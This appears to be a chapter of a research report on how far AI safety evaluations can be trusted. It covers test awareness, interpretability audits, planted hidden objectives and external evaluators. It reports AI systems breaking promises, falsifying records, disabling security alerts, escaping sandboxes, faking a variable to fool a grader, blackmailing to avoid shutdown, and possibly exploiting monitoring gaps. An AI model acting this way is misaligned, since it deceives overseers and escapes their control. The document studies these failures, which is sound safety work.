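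Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed the belief by training. They produced thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party prefers and never how a model behaves, so the copies had no conduct to imitate. Both copies then did the same task, and the measure is the difference between them:

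gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

R is how often a copy does f, here finishing the task dishonestly. Setting the two parties against each other matters because a model that learned only about the grader might treat the grader's preferences as everyone's.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then can't finish its work without the tool. The researchers ran the test on versions of o3 saved at different points in its ability training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that graders reward finished tasks, and 24% when it believed that they reward honesty. For a late version the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

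Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known leanings. It usually identified whom a model had learned to please, though it failed on three of four tests for a model trained to please users. The method also gave a much larger gap, 86 points against 33, for a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned what the documents say. The evidence about training comes from one run of one model family, on mostly short tasks.

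This method can show whether a model's good conduct in a test depends on a belief that may not hold afterwards. For the late version of o3, good conduct largely depended on such a belief. The method does not predict how often a model will lie to customers, and nobody has compared its results with live use.

### Watching live use

Developers who observe AI systems in live use don't have to assume that a test resembles it. OpenAI monitors its agents' work inside the company and publishes some of what it finds. One case might never have occurred to someone writing test scenarios. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

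The drawback is that monitoring can catch a failure only after it has happened, and only if the monitor recognises it. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in ten million conversations. By the rule of three, a developer has to watch 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and by then it will have happened three times on average. Simulation is no quicker, since a replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing the failure. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and still relies on deliberate attacks to test for rarer failures.

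Live rates are also hard to compare because users and their tasks change, and a safeguard that blocks an agent hides what the agent would have done next. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made during that time.

### Why a realistic test expires

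How realistic a test seems depends on the model being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the same audit scenarios on three Claude models and had each one compare its own audits with real conversations. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, ranked the audit as more realistic 66% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 12% and Opus 4.7 3%. An earlier version of their refinement method raised the figure for Opus 4.7 to 11%, close to Sonnet 4.6's figure for the unrefined audits, so the refinement roughly made up for one step in ability.

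Replayed conversations also become outdated because people ask a stronger model to do things they never asked of the old one. A good forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore some evidence that the method works, but developers have to compare forecasts with behaviour in use after each release to know whether it still does.

### Evaluators without the data

Only the company that runs a model has the recent conversations needed for the best forecasts of the model's behaviour, and only that company can check the forecasts afterwards. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be no record of their conversations.

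Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a public substitute for private chat data. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But for six kinds of failure connected with agents' work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, and much of the present worry is about agents.

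Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors because they work at OpenAI and had the private data. An outside evaluator could also use WildChat to forecast the behaviour of another company's model, but would have to ask that company whether the forecast was right.

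## Can looking inside a neural network restore trust by inspection?

Researchers exposed many of the defeat devices in car engines by reading the software. Nobody can read a language model's weights that way, but anyone who has the weights can record the numbers the model computes as it works. If testers can tell from those numbers that a model has recognised a test, or has a goal it doesn't mention, they no longer have to judge it only by what it writes and does.

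### Probes and sparse features

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token of a text. These change with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same once training ends.

A probe is a small formula that looks for one thing in the activations. To build a probe for test recognition, researchers can run the model on texts from tests and on texts from ordinary use, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a list of numbers, v. The score for a new activation, h, is

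s = v · h

which means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding up the results. A high score means that the activation resembles those from tests, though the resemblance may be only one of style. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, cite a finding by Viliana Devbunova that probes trained on benchmark questions and chats mostly track the format of the prompt. Devbunova recovered a real signal only by varying the format and the purpose separately.

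A probe can answer only the question its makers chose. A sparse autoencoder starts without a question and breaks each activation into parts:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, a pattern that the tool has learned from many activations, and each a is the strength of that feature in this activation. Nearly all the a's are zero, so a researcher has only a few features to interpret. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. If the tool never learned a feature for some concept, the researcher won't see that concept.

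*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case where features helped explain a model's answer. Anthropic's testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model called the tool, which suggests that it had worked out the answer itself and then relied on that.

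### Turning activations into text

The paper's main subject is a method that produces descriptions in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and it works like this:

1. The original model reads a text, and researchers record the activation h at one token.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h and writes a description of it.
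3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce h.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions contained much, but not all, of the information in the activations.

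This score doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

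A description from an autoencoder is one model's estimate of what another model's numbers represent, whereas a MYCIN rule was the instruction the program carried out. The estimate is often wrong in its details. According to one description, the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the text, but they cannot similarly check a claim about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true.

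The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identified something that affects the model's output. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

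The best support for the descriptions came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Researchers then suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

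### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting a secret in a model and asking someone else to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues built a well-known such model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

The model's makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 flaws supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, it claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor. The makers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the motive behind all the odd behaviours, which is to do what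 the model believes reward models will score highly.

In earlier games with automated auditors, sparse features helped only when researchers had trained the feature tool on the invented documents, so the tool may have served mainly to search for incriminating data. For the new game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tools on general text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the new method. Without it, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the target.

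That is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. Suppose, as in the earlier example of adversarial search, that half of all the models under audit have a hidden motive. If an audit finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a clean audit hides one is

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 46%

so the audit has lowered the chance by only four points.

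Access to the right training data helped more directly. Auditors that could search only the first set of documents often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. Auditors that could search all the training data did worse because they tended to look in the later stages of training, where they expected misbehaviour to originate. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through did not.

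Testing a method on a single model can't show how well it works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't confess when asked directly. An automated investigator tried various sets of tools on them, and the most effective tools worked from outside the target, using other models to write a wide range of prompts for it. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and better training against confession made the audits harder.

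This dependence is a problem for using the games as evidence about real models. If the success rate changes with the method of planting, it may be a poor guide to behaviours that nobody planted. Redwood Research argues that auditing games do not strongly support developers' claims that their alignment tests are reliable. It cites Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Even with access to internal signals, Taylor and colleagues' auditors at first misjudged most of the models.

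### Internal signs of test recognition

Developers have used the same tools to check whether a model recognizes a test without saying so in its chain of thought. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 tokens at random from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each. A grading model then checked whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The share of responses with such a description was about 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations, as reported earlier. It was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never said it suspected a test.

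Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they strengthened an internal signal linked to being tested and fell when they weakened it. When they rewrote the prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, the measure fell or stayed level, though some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

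These checks show that the measure is related to test recognition, but they don't make 26% the share of problems in which the model believed it was in a test. One positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a whole response. If each description had an independent chance q of being positive, the share of flagged responses would be

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

which reaches 26% when q is only 0.6%. Looking at more tokens would raise the figure without any change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is best for comparing tests or conditions with each other.

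The measure can also be too low. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the autoencoder flagged suspicion in fewer responses than the model stated it in. The suspicion took up a small part of a long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. But even for tokens right beside the stated suspicion, the autoencoder's descriptions did not mention it.

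### The missing effect in Mythos 5.2's system card

Anthropic's later audits looked for cases where recognizing a test influenced what a model did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that the evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema gives 36% for Opus 5.5, close to Mythos 5.1's 35%, and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 26% for SWE-bench Verified, which required only a sign of recognition.

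cheema also complains that confusing wording and incomplete results in the system card leave it unclear how common test awareness was. The more serious objection is still that the card says so little about the direction and size of the effect, and an invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that awareness shaped a choice in 43 of 100 transcripts and that the model misbehaved in 3 of the other 57. If awareness never prevented any misconduct, the rate without it would still be 3%. If it prevented misconduct in all 43, the rate would be 46%.

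Other results for Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret without this information. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But it also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, apart from Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Part of the improvement might therefore come from the model suspecting that it was being tested.

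Awareness probably doesn't explain all of it, though. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same audit scores for awareness, but Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. The audits and the sandbox test used different situations, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Suppressing the signal

The most direct way to measure the effect is to weaken the internal signal of being tested and run the test again. Researchers find a direction v by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matching prompt that says the model is being tested. They then change the activations while the model works:

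h → h + αv

Steering pushes the model away from the state associated with tests when α is negative and towards it when α is positive. If a negative α suppressed the model's awareness of the test perfectly and changed nothing else, the difference between the normal and steered results would measure how much that awareness had affected behaviour.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports an early example, a suppression experiment in which the model sometimes misbehaved more. Such results can mislead in either direction. If behaviour stays good, the suppression may have been incomplete, and if it gets worse, steering may have damaged the model in some other way. Researchers can check for damage by steering in random directions at the same strength.

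Steering can strongly affect what a model writes about tests. Nayan and colleagues cite *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), in which the open-weight model QwQ-32B expressed awareness of a test in 17.8% of cases normally, 58.0% when steered towards awareness and 0.8% when steered away from it.

Changing the training data has been less successful. In a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who worked on OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against scheming said the team had removed examples in which the model mentioned being tested, but such mentions still became more common during training.

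### Recognition, behaviour and control

Suppressing a model's internal signal that it is being tested may affect different models differently. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, while giving it 200 harmful requests. Steering towards "evaluation" made it comply more often, and steering towards "deployment" made it comply less often, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no such effect. Suppressing the signal therefore improved this model's behaviour, whereas it sometimes made Sonnet 4.5's worse.

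Their wider study of 37 open-weight models found that how well a model tells tests from real use, how its behaviour changes, and how easily researchers can alter its judgement were mostly unrelated. They compared six measures across the models, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. In that pair, models that were better at recognising tests changed their answers less when researchers reframed a harmful request (ρ = −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking).

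A model's answers can also get worse while its activations still contain the relevant information. When the researchers reworded a set of questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at telling which came from a test fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the model's activations for the original wording still separated test questions from the others almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5.

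Opposite messages about testing had nearly the same effect on behaviour. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% under the original wording, 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real, and 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the response.

The models had at most 32 billion weights, and the steering experiments covered only a few of the models, so larger models may behave differently. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat any single score for test awareness as an estimate of the evaluation differential, because a probe can detect information about a test that the model doesn't use.

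### Can a model perform for an inspector?

The best argument for inspecting a model's internals is that the model can't easily fake them. Training rewards what a model writes and does, and usually ignores how its activations look to a probe. The inspector also doesn't have to trust the model's account of itself. During its training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then set a variable declaring that it had used none. Nothing it wrote explained why, but the autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to help a user, and that its internals indicated it knew they were wrong. Tests of behaviour could have revealed the actions, but not that the model knew they were wrong.

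This advantage depends on developers leaving the readings out of training. If they rewarded a model for activations that look harmless, it might learn to produce them without becoming safer. Similarly, a chain of thought can become less informative when developers train against a monitor.

A stronger objection is that current methods miss too much. A model with a backdoor (a planted behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) may be unable to describe the trigger, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether their method would detect it. Computing demands also limit how much anyone can inspect. The autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer takes five million tokens. Agents' transcripts are often longer, so auditors must choose where to look.

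Inspection is therefore much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Researchers can check a suspicious reading by other means, as they did with the mistranslated training data, but a clean reading might mean either that nothing is wrong or that the auditor chose the wrong layer, sampled the wrong tokens or used a tool with no feature for the problem. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. According to the LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR rated its agreement "Uncertain" when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals.

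## Whose word is relied on when tests do not settle the matter?

Almost no one who relies on a language model can examine its activations, watch it at work or repeat its developer's tests. Users learn the test results from the developer or an outside evaluator, so they are partly trusting those organisations.

### Why outsiders ask for figures

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt strict numerical rules mainly when powerful outsiders don't trust their judgement. British actuaries told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could replace the discretion of an experienced actuary. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours, was more exposed to attack than the actuaries. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies opposed its projects, and the Corps defended them with increasingly uniform rules for weighing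 costs against benefits. Opponents who neither knew nor trusted the engineers could then check their calculations.

DARPA's speech contests fit this account, because managers who could not judge the researchers' ideas could still compare error rates. Even more people could check the MNIST leaderboard, since anyone could download the test images and recompute the error of a published method.

A confidential evaluation also produces a figure, but outsiders can't recompute it. Suppose a developer reports that an unreleased model scored 30% on a secret set of questions about biological weapons. Publishing the questions might help an attacker, and nobody outside the company has the model. The secrecy may be justified, but readers then have to trust whoever ran the test, and Porter's outsiders wanted figures so that they could avoid relying on that kind of trust.

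Test results need interpreting even when they are reported honestly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that results from before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. Somebody has to judge how wide the gap between tests and real use is for a particular model, and that person is usually an expert whose judgement outsiders can't check.

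### Several lines of argument at once

Developers have responded by combining different kinds of evidence. In its December 2026 account, OpenAI describes using fixed tests, observation and adversarial audits together. The fixed tests cover known failures, such as agents attacking systems outside their task or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Observation begins before a model is finished. OpenAI counts signs of misbehaviour at successive points in reinforcement learning and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause training. Its auditor agents look for failures that the other methods have missed.

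A model may recognise a fixed test. Observation can miss rare failures, and it reflects how OpenAI's own researchers work, which may differ from how customers work. OpenAI also warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, so a combination of methods that worked for an older model needs checking again.

How much a combination helps depends on whether its parts can fail together. Suppose three kinds of test each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that all three assume the model can't recognise a test, that there is a 10% chance this is false, and that a dangerous model which recognises tests passes every one. The chance that all three miss becomes

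0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 10.7%

In general, if q is the chance that the shared assumption is false, m the miss rate when it is true and n the number of tests, the chance is

q + (1 − q)mⁿ

Adding more tests of this kind shrinks only the second term. A fourth one would bring the chance down to 10.1%, and no number of them could bring it below 10%. A fourth check that also misses 20% of dangerous models, but works whether or not the model recognises tests, helps far more:

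0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁴ = 2.1%

Anthropic tries to find checks of this sort in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. According to Kumari, the company intends to keep parallel lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use. The report bases its case about misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour the developers did not intend, on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The second claim is weaker but still useful, because it covers the case in which the first is wrong.

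Anthropic supports the first claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. These kinds of evidence are probably less independent than they look, since much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models presumably came from testing them too.

Monitoring may also share the tests' weakness. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand human oversight better than researchers believe, and might therefore be able to exploit gaps in monitoring. A model that can exploit those gaps and recognise tests could defeat both lines of argument with much the same skill. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which outside researchers attacked internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. In both, the researchers found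 new vulnerabilities. Monitoring is still useful, but it would be a mistake to multiply its miss rate by the tests' as if the two were independent.

### What METR saw and what readers saw

Anthropic's August report also covered the speed of its own research. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this threshold in two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic has said that by the time it reaches the threshold, it plans to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development.

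The public report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

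The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that some margin remained, and a margin of 0.03 is very small compared with the uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's later estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

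METR's best guess in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR based these estimates on about eleven weeks of work with internal data and interviews with staff. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

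Readers therefore rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure. In Toulmin's terms, their datum is METR's estimate of about 80%, and their warrant is that METR generally judges such evidence well and reports it honestly. Under Durán and Formanek's reliabilism, a record of past successes would support that warrant, but METR has few earlier estimates of this kind that anyone can check against an outcome.

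A dispute over the assessment shows how redactions keep readers from checking its conclusion. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI), Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he reads the test scores as showing progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. Shlegeris may be right, but Ord can't examine the redacted parts to check.

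Outsiders could still do some checking. Anthropic's speed-up looked smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own past ones. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold. Days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The filing supports METR's judgement, though it comes from the company whose data METR had used.

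Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious for anyone who thinks the speed is dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material had to stay secret for safety.

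Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. Other companies could try to reproduce a safety method that seemed to work. Publication would also expose careless or overly friendly evaluators, who are hard to spot when they release only a verdict.

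### Auditors who need the company's permission

Evaluators depend on AI companies for access even when they take no money from them. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for the companies' money, but donors cannot give it Anthropic's internal data. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that some researchers and evaluators worry that AI companies could influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to sensitive information.

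METR's terms with Anthropic have varied a good deal:

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, published 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions |
| Assessment of research speed, published 5 November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact anything non-public; redacted most of the strongest evidence |
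| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval; may redact only limited categories |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, add that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. Nothing was redacted from this published review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, but a great deal was redacted from the other, which drew on far more internal data. Better access gives an evaluator stronger evidence, but more of that evidence is material the company wants to keep secret. Even with such access, however, a published review need not lose important evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study in early 2026, including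 the models' raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions.

The embedded arrangement addresses part of the criticism. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is allowed to describe the kind of material Anthropic removes and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator working on these terms. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

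METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic is better evidence of its independence than any contract. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One fault was that the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse. METR's agreement that the July models posed little catastrophic risk carries much more weight because METR does not approve every report it reads.

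Companies also sometimes publish findings that make them look worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August report disclosed this eleven-month lapse and lowered the safety verdict Anthropic had given itself in February. Such admissions are easier to believe than reassurances, but they don't cover problems the company has missed.

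Preparing for an outside review can help a developer find what its own checks missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

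It is unclear whether the embedded METR team, which has six people, can keep up with a company of this size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with what it produces. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both can be right, since the team may find serious problems in the areas it examines but tell the public little about the others. Anthropic, which invited METR, compares the team to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, but banks have to admit those inspectors.

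Governments have so far relied mostly on pledges. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories.

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed existing rules. Cotra objects to the current enthusiasm for auditing on the grounds that AI safety has nothing similar, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. For now, Cotra would prefer outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risks and publishing evidence that others could later use to write standards.
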